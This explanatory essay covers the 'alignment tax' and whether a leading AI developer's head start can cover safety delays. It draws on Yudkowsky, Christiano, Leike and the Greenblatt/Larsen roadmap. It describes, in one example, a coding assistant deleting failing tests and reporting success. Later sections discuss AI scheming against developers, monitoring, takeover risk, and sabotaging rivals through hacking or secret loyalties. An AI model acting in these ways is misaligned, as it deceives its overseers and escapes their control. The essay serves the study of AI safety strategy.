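# The alignment tax and what a leading AI developer's head start can pay for

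## What the alignment tax is and how a lead could pay it

The alignment tax is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building an AI system that is aligned rather than one that is not. Writers on AI safety use the term when they ask whether companies will accept these disadvantages to make their systems safe. Some of them connect it to the lead, which is the time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of its nearest rival. That developer could accept a delay for the sake of safety and still finish first, as long as the delay was shorter than its lead.

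Politicians and companies now argue about slowing down in similar terms. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems came near a danger threshold. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do, which in effect ties their caution to the size of their lead.

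### Frontier developers, aligned systems and the baseline

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. California Assembly staff, in their analysis of a 2025 bill, described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The resulting law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Any number of companies can meet this definition at once, but the size of a lead depends only on the company in front and the one just behind it. Computing power is at best a rough guide to which two those are.

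In *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2020) called an AI system aligned if it tries to do what humans want it to do. He distinguished this from competence, which is how well the system does it. A coding assistant that leaves a bug because the problem was too hard is not competent enough. An assistant that deletes the failing tests and reports success is misaligned, and more skill might only help it hide the deletion. Christiano thought competence might well improve with time, but alignment would probably remain a separate problem even with more sophisticated systems.

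The unaligned baseline is the system the same developer could have built with the same knowledge and resources but without the alignment work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, uses a pretrained model as the baseline. Such a model has learned from a large body of text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. If it scores Z on some task and the more aligned version scores a lower Z′, there is an alignment tax on that task.

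The alignment tax is measured against what the same developer could have built without the alignment work, not against rivals' models. A developer may therefore have incurred a large tax even if its aligned model beats every rival's, or none even if its model trails the field. A company can test its pretrained model and its finished model on the same questions, but it can't observe when it would have released a product without the alignment work, so estimates of lost time rest on a guess.

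### The tax and its two extremes

The reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-running interest in AI safety, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, compared with the cost of building an unaligned one. The entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has nearly the same definition, and both entries also call it the "safety tax".

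The LessWrong contributors warn that this is not a tax in the ordinary sense, since nobody collects it and money is only part of it. The term also covers extra developer time, extra computing power and lower performance. Wiktionary defines *alignment tax* more narrowly, as a loss of capabilities in the system. That definition leaves out delay, the part that a lead can make up for most directly.

The alignment tax can fall anywhere between two extremes. If there is no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum, aligning the system removes all of its usefulness, so the developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without the benefits of AI. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *What is an alignment tax?*, this could happen if the aligned system took forever to develop, needed infinite computing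 power, or was completely useless once finished.

The LessWrong contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes. That rules out very little, since the range includes both a two-week delay and a ten-year one. A lead can make a difference to safety only if the tax is above zero and finite, because a leader facing no tax doesn't need a lead, and no lead is long enough to cover an infinite tax. Within that range, it matters a good deal whether the lead is long enough to cover the tax.

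### The lead and the simplest test

A leading developer's lead can be pictured as the number of months its nearest follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped work today. In slides on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) treated this gap as depending on how much developers share. He suggested, with question marks, a couple of years if they share little and a few months if they share a lot. If they share everything, the gap is zero.

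Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explains why the gap matters for safety. A method for controlling an advanced AI system may depend on the details of that system, in which case its developer can invent or install some necessary part of the method only after the rest of the system is highly developed. Bostrom gives the example of controls that take six more months to design, build and test once the AI is otherwise fully functional. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may be overtaken by a less careful developer, and perhaps lose any influence over what happens next. The more competitors there are with nearly the same technology, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

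A simple test of what a leader can afford follows from this. Let L be the lead and let D be a one-off delay that the leader accepts for the sake of alignment, both in months. The leader can afford the delay, in the sense that no rival overtakes it, if

D ≤ L.

The leader's aligned system arrives D months after the day its unaligned system could have been ready, and the rival's equally capable system arrives L months after that same day. If D is less than L, the leader is still first, by L − D months. If D equals L, the two systems arrive at the same time. If D is greater than L, the rival has the only system at that level for D − L months, and that system may or may not be aligned.

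If a leader is six months ahead, a four-month delay leaves it two months ahead, while a nine-month delay puts it three months behind its rival. Six months is a plausible figure, since Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, built one of his plans around a leading AI company that has between two and nine months to use. A nine-month lead would just cover the nine-month delay, but a two-month lead wouldn't cover even the four-month one. Whether a leader can do a given piece of safety work without falling behind therefore depends on the size of its lead.

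The test only shows whether the leader would stay first. A delay that passes it can still be expensive because, as Leike points out, each day of waiting loses a company the revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model, even if it has no competitors. A company may therefore have enough lead time and choose not to use it. Failing the test also doesn't prove that the leader should skip the work. If the rival is just as careful, coming second may not harm safety. And if an unaligned system would be a disaster for everyone, including the company that built it, there is little benefit in building one first.

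### What the test takes for granted

The inequality is short because it leaves a good deal out. It relies on five assumptions:

- The cost of alignment is a delay, so a developer can pay it in months.
- The leader knows how long the delay will be before it decides to accept it.
- The leader pays once, and later systems bring no further bill.
- Rivals keep to the same pace whatever the leader does.
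- The leader can measure its lead.

Each of these can fail. Bostrom himself considers a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Such a system need not be late at all. It could be ready on the same day as the unsafe version and still lose to it, and before anyone could set that handicap against a six-month lead they would have to find some way of turning speed into months. (A lead may still help, as Bostrom notes, since a developer far enough in front can get by with a less efficient system for a time.)

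The delay is also hard to forecast, even for people who have been through it before. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took his team about nine months, and that the team could later produce a pretty good model within three because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warns against expecting the next model to take three months or less, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models. Uncertainty about D also makes the risk greater than the average suggests. Suppose that a leader with a six-month lead thinks a delay of three months and a delay of eight months equally likely. The average delay of five and a half months is shorter than the lead, but the leader still has an even chance of losing first place.

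Repeated delays similarly use up a lead. If alignment work delays each of the leader's new systems by two months and doesn't delay its rival, a six-month lead is gone after three systems, even though each delay seemed acceptable at the time.

Rivals learn from whoever is in front. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other developers see that a breakthrough is possible and put a lot of effort into repeating it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release, using only limited public information. If a leader reveals a finished system and then pauses to align it, the follower may speed up during the pause, so that L shrinks while the leader is still using it. The leader might not notice, because much of what a rival has built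 is unreleased.

The main views of the alignment tax differ over these assumptions. People who want a leading developer to budget its lead for safety work can accept most of them as a rough approximation. Others count several kinds of tax, only some of which a lead can cover, or expect the tax to change as AI becomes more capable. Some doubt that D has a known value, because nobody yet has a method whose duration could be estimated, and others think D is already close to zero.

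## Where the idea came from: extra development time, and a cost to pay or reduce

The alignment tax began as a claim about how long a project would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He posted it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, as a proposition that readers could vote on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

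Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't give it good ones. They agreed that alignment needed separate work but doubted it would add much development time.

### The 2017 proposition

The proposition compares two projects. A responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Another project cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with no limits on its abilities. Both can draw on the same ideas and discoveries about AI capabilities, and they have similar computing resources. Yudkowsky claims that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project will need more serial time than the corner-cutting one, by at least 50%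 or two years, whichever is less.

Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another. If a team has to finish testing one design before it can choose the next, doubling the number of engineers won't halve the wait. A 50% increase in serial time is different from a 50% increase in work. A careful project could do three times as much work and still finish on schedule if its staff could do all the extra work in parallel.

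The condition about equal ideas and equipment isolates the effect of care. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a responsible project with better researchers or more computers might well beat a careless one. But the two projects may build different kinds of system. The work he describes is for a "Task AGI", which carries out particular jobs for its operators, while the corner-cutting project builds something without limits. The responsible project may therefore finish later and with a weaker system. The simple test of a lead misses this second disadvantage because it assumes the systems are equally capable.

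The 25% condition is a low standard, since a project with a 70% chance of failure would meet it. The extra time in the proposition is what a developer needs for a somewhat better than one-in-four chance of success. A developer who wanted a 90% chance would presumably need longer, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much longer.

### What the minimum implies for a lead

Let T be the serial time, in years, that the corner-cutting project needs. The least extra time for the responsible project is then

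D = min(T/2, 2).

The extra time is half of T for projects of up to four years. Beyond that it stays at two years, so its share of the total shrinks as T grows.

| Corner-cutting project | Least extra time | Responsible project | Extra time as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 18 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
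| 8 years | 2 years | 10 years | 25% |

Suppose that the leader takes the responsible path and its nearest rival cuts corners. If the lead L is under two years, the test D ≤ L limits T to 2L. A six-month lead therefore covers the minimum extra time for a project that would take up to a year with all corners cut. In Greenblatt's range, a two-month lead would cover the minimum for projects of up to four months, and a nine-month lead would cover it for projects of up to eighteen months. Because the minimum is capped at two years, a lead of two years or more would cover it for a project of any length.

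The extra time needed then depends heavily on when T starts. A developer might have worked on its system for five years and be able to finish in one more. If the precautions affect only the last stage, T is one year and a six-month lead is just enough. If they should have shaped the design from the beginning, T is six years, the extra time is at least two years, and a six-month lead is far too short. Some of Yudkowsky's precautions limit which components a team can use at all, and such limits are hard to add at the end.

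The proposition gives only a minimum for the ordinary case, so a lead that passes this test may still be too short. Yudkowsky expects some important idea to take 500% more work than planned, or to require solving a deep problem in AI. One such surprise could account for the entire minimum. If a step takes up a tenth of the corner-cutting schedule and needs 500% more time, that step alone lengthens the schedule by half.

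### The case from other engineering

Yudkowsky's first argument is that strong demands on a system normally lengthen its development by at least half, in any field. He lists six such demands and thinks that each of them would be enough by itself:

- safety of any kind
- reliable behavior in new situations that nobody can test in advance and that allow only one attempt
- reliable behavior under strong forces
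- dependable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
- resistance to strong optimization, meaning a powerful search for ways to reach a goal, which can push a system into unusual operations
- close agreement with complicated details of what the user wants

An aligned superhuman AI would probably have to meet most of these at once. A comment on the Arbital page adds that a project facing two or more would need extraordinary luck to finish with less than 50% extra development time.

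Yudkowsky's examples come from several fields. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, so its builders check it far more than they otherwise would. Rockets would be much cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line, by having several people review and approve each part. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, kept their code smaller than that of larger Linux projects and probably spent well over 50% more time on each function. Yudkowsky also thinks safety would add over 50% to the cost of hospital equipment even without the bureaucracy, because manufacturers have to test it properly to avoid killing patients. He suggests that surgeons take at least 50% longer to operate on a person than they would to perform an equally complex operation on a large plant,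 if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable.

He adds that low estimates deserve distrust because AI problems have often turned out to be harder than people expected. He mentions the story of a professor who gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He also recalls an experiment in which students' average-case forecasts for their own work were indistinguishable from their best-case forecasts, and the results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. Someone who expects alignment to add little time may be imagining a project in which nothing goes wrong.

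### The case from the work itself

Yudkowsky also describes what a careful team would have to do. It would build extra parts for monitoring the AI and making its reasoning visible, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first one. It would avoid putting a huge neural network in any part of the system that people needed to understand. It would have to rework any newly proposed optimization method to fit the system's safety rules, then study it for dangers. The team might also refuse to rent computers from Amazon because it didn't trust Amazon with its code or want its AI so close to the Internet.

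Requiring people to approve every major action would slow the work down further, because the system could go no faster than they could read and decide, and adding computers wouldn't help. Before deployment, the programmers would have a long conversation with the AI about what it expected to happen after each action, while colleagues slowed the AI down to examine its internal reasoning.

The responsible team would also stop work whenever the AI did something unexpected until it understood what had happened, while a corner-cutting team could try different patches until the program seemed to run again. The time lost to these stops may be the hardest part of the delay to forecast, because it depends on how many surprises there are and how long each takes to explain.

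Yudkowsky argues that a team can't take only the few precautions that matter, because nobody knows beforehand which ones those are. His example is the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. If engineers had known that the seals would be the part to fail, they could have strengthened those alone. Without that knowledge, they would have had to make every part stronger than it needed to be. He thinks Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years for a similar reason, since their builders couldn't calculate how much stone was enough and so used more than they needed. A team that doesn't fully understand its AI is in the same position, and the less time it has to learn, the more of its precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

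These precautions don't all cause the same kind of delay. A team builds a monitoring system once, though the system may need updates. Requiring human approval slows the AI for as long as the rule lasts. Giving up a more powerful component may make the finished system worse at its job without delaying it. Yudkowsky counts all of these toward development time, presumably assuming that the team keeps working until its system is good enough to use.

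### How far the argument goes

The case gives good reason to think that alignment takes extra time, but much less reason to settle on 50%. Many of the examples are about money or effort. NASA's hundredfold figure is a cost per line of code, and an agency that pays for many reviewers at once may finish only slightly later than one that pays for few. The OpenBSD and surgery examples give figures for time, but Yudkowsky introduces both with "probably". He offers no measurement of two comparable projects, one careful and one careless, and such a pair would be hard to find because people rarely build the same system both ways.

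The total delay also depends on how much of the project safety work slows. If it makes a fifth of the project take 50% longer, the whole project takes only 10% longer. Yudkowsky assumes that alignment affects more of the project than this. He compares it to a feature that affects every aspect of a piece of software and must be highly reliable, and asks whether any project manager would promise to include it for just 10% more time. That is a fair question if alignment does affect everything, but someone who thinks a developer can add it in a separate stage at the end, after building a capable system in the usual way, has no reason to accept the comparison.

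A deeper problem is that the analogies mostly concern systems whose ways of failing were largely known. Makers of hospital equipment know many of the ways a machine can hurt a patient, so they can write down the tests and estimate how long they will take. The builders of the first superhuman AI would have to work out what to test for. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in a later dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One character explains that for a very simple system connected to the Internet, an ordinarily cautious person might look up the usual defenses and rely on existing software. If a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices, she calls it "serious business". This suggests that the older examples understate the time alignment needs, because most of them leave out the time it took to discover the precautions. It also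 means the examples can't support any particular figure.

The rocket example raises a different difficulty, because a rocket that explodes delivers nothing, so even a careless builder has to do most of the work that stops it from exploding. Similarly, a company selling a coding assistant needs it to follow instructions, whether or not the company cares about long-term safety. Work that both projects must do isn't part of the difference between them. This objection to Yudkowsky's claim applies to all alignment work except the part that a corner-cutting developer could skip and still get a powerful system. He clearly thinks that part is large, because an unaligned superintelligence would be extremely capable without doing what anyone wanted.

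His point about overoptimistic forecasts has a limit too, because careless projects also run late. Suppose the managers expect the corner-cutting version to take one year and the aligned version eighteen months, but both take twice as long as planned. The aligned version still takes 50% longer, but the gap has grown from six months to a year. A leader that had set aside six months would need six more, unless its rival's work had also slipped.

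Even so, Yudkowsky chose a modest figure. Several of his examples suggest increases far above 50%, so the claim could hold even if most of them turned out to be poor guides. He adds that alignment "could be easy in theory" and still take 50% more time in practice, as novel software often does when it has to work the first time. He says that an easy way to specify how a superintelligence should make decisions would undermine the claim, because it would make much of the extra work unnecessary. He thinks this is unlikely, but admits that he has trouble understanding why anyone who shares his premises would reject his conclusion, and closes by asking what he is missing.

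### Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax

Two years later, the question had shifted from how long alignment would take to what people could do about the cost. In *AI alignment landscape*, Paul Christiano (2019) shared slides from his talk at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. On the main slide, he divided the task of making AI go well into making AI competent, making it aligned and coping with its effects on the world. He placed the alignment tax under alignment and divided the possible responses into paying the tax and reducing it.

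According to LessWrong contributors, paying the tax requires companies, governments and others in a position to deploy a system to be willing to bear the extra expense and wait until it is aligned. The EA Forum entry mentions two ways to bring this about: persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. The difference matters to a leader. Suppose it has a six-month lead and alignment takes an extra year. If only the leader waits, a rival that cuts corners finishes six months before it. If both agree to take the same precautions and lose a year, the leader still finishes six months ahead.

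Reducing the tax means making alignment require less sacrifice, and Christiano included two kinds of research that could do this. The first is advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. For example, a method might produce decisions that people can readily check but need three times as much computing power as its rivals. Better engineering might close that gap, so that developers could choose the method without giving anything up. The method has to improve faster than its rivals, because the gap remains if they all improve at the same rate. This is why the reference entries describe the work as "differentially" advancing such algorithms.

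Researchers can also start with the algorithms that developers already use and look for ways to align them. They avoid the risk of spending years on a method that the industry ignores, but they have to deal with whatever properties the popular algorithms have. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Christiano's post, noted that Christiano was thinking mostly about systems that learn, rather than ones that plan or deduce. Shah wasn't sure that Christiano's map would work as well for very different kinds of AI, such as powerful deductive algorithms.

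The LessWrong contributors set a practical target for both kinds of research. For any algorithm that might be unaligned, the extra cost of an aligned version should be low enough that developers would be willing to pay it. The tax doesn't have to fall to zero. If a company will accept a delay of at most three months, cutting the delay from a year to four months won't change what it does, but cutting one more month might.

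Shah's comment also shows that Christiano's tax covers less than Yudkowsky's extra time. On Christiano's map, the tax applies only to alignment, not to competence. Shah broadly agreed, reasoning that a system with the right motivation would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make the reliability of its other abilities less important. Yudkowsky's demands include reliable performance under strange conditions, and Christiano would count at least some of that as competence. So the tax can be low in Christiano's sense even if the delay is long in Yudkowsky's, if most of the time goes into making a well-intentioned system dependable.

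The map includes work for people who do no technical research. Shah divided strategy and policy work into improving society's ability to pay for the extra technical work and improving its ability to handle the effects of AI. Better coordination can help with both. He gave the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that had recently caused a debate about whether developers should publish such systems. The concerns raised in that debate had helped researchers develop ways to detect machine-written text, which he counted as extra technical work, and coordinate on when not to release a model, which he counted as handling the effects.

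### Who gets the credit

Later writers have credited the idea to Yudkowsky and its popularity to Christiano. That seems reasonable, although Yudkowsky's page is about development time and never uses the word "tax". The EA Forum entry lists the page, which it dates 22 February 2017, as further reading. It cites the published version of Christiano's talk, from April 2020, for the choice between paying the tax and reducing it. A contributor who helped propose the entry said the talk seemed to be "the standard go-to at the moment", which is some evidence of how people were learning the term.

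The LessWrong entry gives Christiano the same credit, but this is weak confirmation because LessWrong contributors copied the entry from the EA Forum and then revised it. Some of the later confusion over the term comes from this history. Yudkowsky compared the time that two projects would take, and the reference entries also included computing power and loss of performance. AI companies later used the term for the drop in a model's test scores during alignment training.

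### A second way to afford safety

Yudkowsky's proposition is a forecast. A developer that accepts it and has too short a lead can try to lengthen the lead, persuade its rivals to wait, or give up on being both careful and first. Christiano treated the alignment tax as something research could reduce. On that view, a developer with a small lead can also look for an alignment method with a lower tax, or use one that somebody else has found.

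The arithmetic is simple if the cost is a delay. Let r be the share by which alignment lengthens a project, so that the delay is rT. The leader can afford it if

rT ≤ L, or r ≤ L/T.

A developer with a six-month lead might have a project that would take two years with all corners cut. At Yudkowsky's minimum of 50% extra time, the delay is a year, so the lead is six months too short. If research reduces the extra time to 25%, the delay is six months and the lead just covers it. This helps the developer as much as doubling its lead would. It could also combine the two approaches, for instance by reducing the delay to nine months and getting its rival to agree to wait three months.

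Yudkowsky's proposition doesn't seem to rule this out. It assumes that both projects have the same discoveries about AI capabilities, but doesn't specify how much people already know about alignment when the projects begin. Better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning, for example, could shorten several steps on his list. He still thinks that anyone with a serious plan will have a long list of precautions, some of which take more work. If he is right, research can reduce the extra development time toward 50% but not usually below it, and a leader with a six-month lead on a two-year project would still lose first place. Christiano's framing sets no such minimum. They disagree over whether some alignment work must always happen slowly and in sequence, and neither the 2017 page nor the 2019 slides contain data that could settle the question.

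Research also takes time, so its benefit to the leader depends on who does it and when. If the leader stops for four months to find a method that saves three, it ends up a month worse off. If academics or another company found the method earlier, or if the leader's own staff can work on it while the rest of the project continues, the leader saves the three months without losing any of its lead. Publishing the method doesn't necessarily hurt the leader either. A rival that can align its system in three months rather than a year has less to gain from cutting corners, and the leader has less to fear if the rival catches up. But the same technique might also make the rival's system more capable, in which case publishing it would shorten the leader's lead as well as the delay.

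## The view that a leader should budget its lead for safety work

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treated the extra time that aligning an AI system may take as a budgeting problem. He asked how much time people would have for safety work under different political conditions, and how they should use it.

### Five plans and the time in each

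Greenblatt described five plans, A to E, ordered from the most political will to the least. When governments and companies care less about misaligned AI, there is less time to deal with it.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
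| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or no lead, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

With ten years, developers could invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities advanced slowly and under control. A company with two to nine months would instead aim to hand off most research and strategic decisions to AI systems quickly. Greenblatt accepts that such a handoff might be "janky". The team in Plan D would try to get the company's AI systems to do safety research and prepare for a handoff that had some chance of being safe. In Plan E hardly anyone is doing the work, so the priority is to build political will.

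Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one person's judgments, though his record gives them some weight. He was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI in 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). But forecasters can get better at predicting a year of AI progress by checking their earlier predictions, and they have no past takeover to learn from.

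A leader also can't use the two figures to work out how much risk an extra month removes, because Plan A has more than just extra time compared with Plan E. It also has governments that take the danger seriously and developers that put a lot of effort into safety. A company that didn't care about misalignment might do very little to reduce the risk even with ten more years.

Greenblatt considered both how likely and how risky each plan was, and concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A is the safest of the five. That leaves much of the responsibility with the staff and leaders of AI companies.

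### Ten years by agreement

The ten years in Plan A would come from governments making everyone wait, not from any company having a ten-year lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes in detail how this could happen, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Each government would have to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would trace existing AI chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centers, which the other side's auditors could inspect. In the scenario, governments could find an estimated 98.5% of the chips. The technology for monitoring the data centers would take another one to two years to get ready, which is longer than any lead in Plan C. A company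 that wanted to use its lead to wait for an international agreement would probably need the preparations to be well under way already.

An agreement between countries also allows a longer pause than one company's lead does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed one such scenario, Plan A, in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarized. Under Plan A, countries pause once they reach AI that outperforms top human experts, and they can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A company relying on its lead has to resume development when a rival is about to overtake it, even if its safety work is unfinished.

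### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a roadmap for a company in this position, as a supplement to *AI 2040*. They describe it as "a very rough draft" that readers should treat as internal research notes. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* (2026), by another writer, condenses and rearranges it. Larsen agreed with part of the distillation but didn't have time to review it properly, and Greenblatt didn't respond, so it may not always match their thinking.

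Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is in front and that rivals, American or foreign, will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They also assume that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of AI takeover, but lean toward going ahead and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning. The plan could also suit a US government that wanted to regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

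The roadmap begins with a preparation period, which is already under way. It lasts until AI systems speed up the labor in AI research about threefold, or can do virtually all of the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Before then, in the authors' view, the systems are too weak to pose a major existential risk or to transform safety research.

After that point the company uses AI labor for safety. The systems are now good enough to do a lot of useful research, but they might also be capable of dangerous scheming, which means secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate. The company therefore has to protect itself from the same systems it relies on to make later ones safer.

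The company then stops making its AI more capable in general, and this pause uses up most of its lead. By default, it pauses when its systems have just enough general ability that they could take over from people if they were also aligned. Such systems could automate at least AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. The company uses the pause to make the systems trustworthy and to improve the particular skills they will need, such as judging research that is hard to check.

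The next stage is the handoff, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, respond to outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. People in the company no longer need an overall strategy. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend handing off at this level because the AI systems would work so much faster than people that they would probably manage the situation better.

The company needs to use these few months to build a first set of AI systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Those systems would do the remaining work towards a complete method for aligning superintelligence. This is a smaller task than the one in Yudkowsky's proposition, where the responsible project had to finish an aligned advanced AI itself. But small mistakes are riskier, because a hidden flaw in the first systems could pass to every later one.

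### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with six months to spend on safety work should wait before using them. If it waits, its AI systems will be more capable and can do more safety research in a month. The company can also study systems closer to the ones it is worried about.

Their estimates give a rough idea of the difference. Let a be the factor by which AI speeds up the labor in AI research. One of the estimates takes the speedup in safety research to be

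a^0.6.

Safety research speeds up less because its results are harder to verify and researchers are more confused about what to do. When a is 3, at the end of the preparation period, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. When a is 15, the level at which the authors expect AI to be a superhuman coder, it goes about 5.1 times as fast. At the earlier point, a four-month pause therefore produces as much safety research as just under 8 months of work without AI, and at the later point as much as about 20 months.

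Larsen guesses, with great uncertainty, that *a* will be between 5 and 100 when AI is capable enough for a handoff. By the same formula, the four-month pause would then be worth from about 10 months to more than five years. The top of that range is probably too high, because the authors expect safety research to fall further behind once AI passes the level of a superhuman coder.

Even the lower figures may overstate how much research the pause would produce, since they convert faster labor directly into finished research. Some steps have to follow one another, and people have to understand the results before they can trust them. Greenblatt and Larsen make a similar point in explaining why the company shouldn't normally wait for still more capable systems. They expect human understanding to limit the work beyond the handoff level, so smarter AI wouldn't speed up safety research.

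Waiting to pause is also risky, because on the way to the handoff level the company has to work with increasingly capable systems that may be scheming. The argument for a late pause depends on existing safeguards holding until then, which Greenblatt and Larsen think is likely but not certain. If the safeguards fail earlier, an earlier pause is more attractive, though Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some extra danger at that stage to save more time for the handoff. A company with an unusually large lead could pause at both points. A company might also slow down early if its rivals depend on its leaked models, because they would slow down too.

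The plan also needs someone to recognize the right moment and act on it. Greenblatt and Larsen instead expect real companies to push past the threshold too quickly and then hand off too late, as people who wanted to stay involved gradually lost track of what the AI was doing. Such a company would never deliberately use its lead.

### Why the company keeps some of its lead

Under the simple test D ≤ L, a leader with a six-month lead can pause for six months. Greenblatt and Larsen think the company should end the pause sooner, because after the handoff its AI systems will need time to keep each new generation aligned and competent while less careful rivals catch up.

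Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that the company pauses for P months. After the handoff, a careless developer would need T months to reach the next decisive level of AI, and the company's precautions make this stage longer by a share s. The company stays ahead if

P + sT ≤ L.

A company with a six-month lead that pauses for four months has two months left for the slowdown, sT. If the next stage takes a careless developer four months, the company can be up to 50% slower without falling behind, but only 25% slower if the stage takes eight months. After a six-month pause, it couldn't be any slower without falling behind.

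A longer pause makes scheming less likely and the handoff safer, but it also makes it more likely that a rival overtakes the company. The company should pause for longer if researchers find evidence of scheming or the work takes longer than they expected, and for less time if competitors turn out to be closer than it thought. Greenblatt and Larsen do not specify a fixed share of the lead to keep.

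The company would have to make this decision without knowing L. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead and plans a four-month pause, keeping two months in reserve. If it is actually only three months ahead, its rival passes it a month before the pause ends. An error of this size is plausible given the authors' range of 1 to 12 months.

A leader can also use AI labor to gain more time. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest demonstrating the dangers to governments, so that they become more willing to make sacrifices for a delay, and developing technology to verify international agreements. They also mention weapons that could threaten a rival's data centers, though these weapons would create a new danger if misaligned AI got control of them. If this work succeeded, the company might move from Plan C to Plan B or even Plan A. But the work would use some of the AI labor that the company needs for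 alignment.

### Cheap and expensive alignment after the handoff

The alignment tax remains after the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways the AI systems in charge could prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence, and much depends on how large the tax still is.

If those systems solve alignment and using the solution requires little sacrifice, the company can give it to its competitors. They would have little reason to refuse, and the world would end up with many aligned AI systems under different developers. The sacrifice would have to be small enough for the most determined competitor, who may accept much less of one than the company that developed the solution.

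If the alignment tax stays high, competitors that are racing hard won't use alignment methods even when they are freely available. Greenblatt and Larsen think such a competitor's AI would very probably go rogue. The leader could then try to outrun everyone, first by using AI to improve its software very quickly and then by developing powerful physical technology. But it would still bear the alignment tax, and if the tax were too high, a rival that skipped alignment could overtake it.

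Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring everyone to use the expensive solution. The company could instead push for rules barring all its competitors from building AI. That would protect its lead more completely but give one company control of the technology, which rivals and other governments would presumably resist.

The company could also stop its competitors by sabotage, such as hacking them, giving their AI systems secret loyalties or, at the extreme, taking over the world. Such sabotage could prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but only if one company and its AI systems seized much of the same power. It would also be disastrous if the company had misjudged its own AI. A competitor that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress or attack first, so even planning sabotage could make the race more dangerous.

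Pausing is therefore most useful if it leads to a safety method with an alignment tax low enough for other developers to adopt it. Such a method could make everyone safer, even if the company that paused for six months to develop it then lost first place. If the same pause produces a safe system with a large permanent handicap, the company may be unable to keep up.

### Why takeover may still be the likeliest outcome

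Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They think one to twelve months is too short to provide a high degree of safety. The company would sometimes have to go ahead despite a substantial risk because waiting would expose it to greater risks from outside, and it couldn't estimate its own risk with much confidence.

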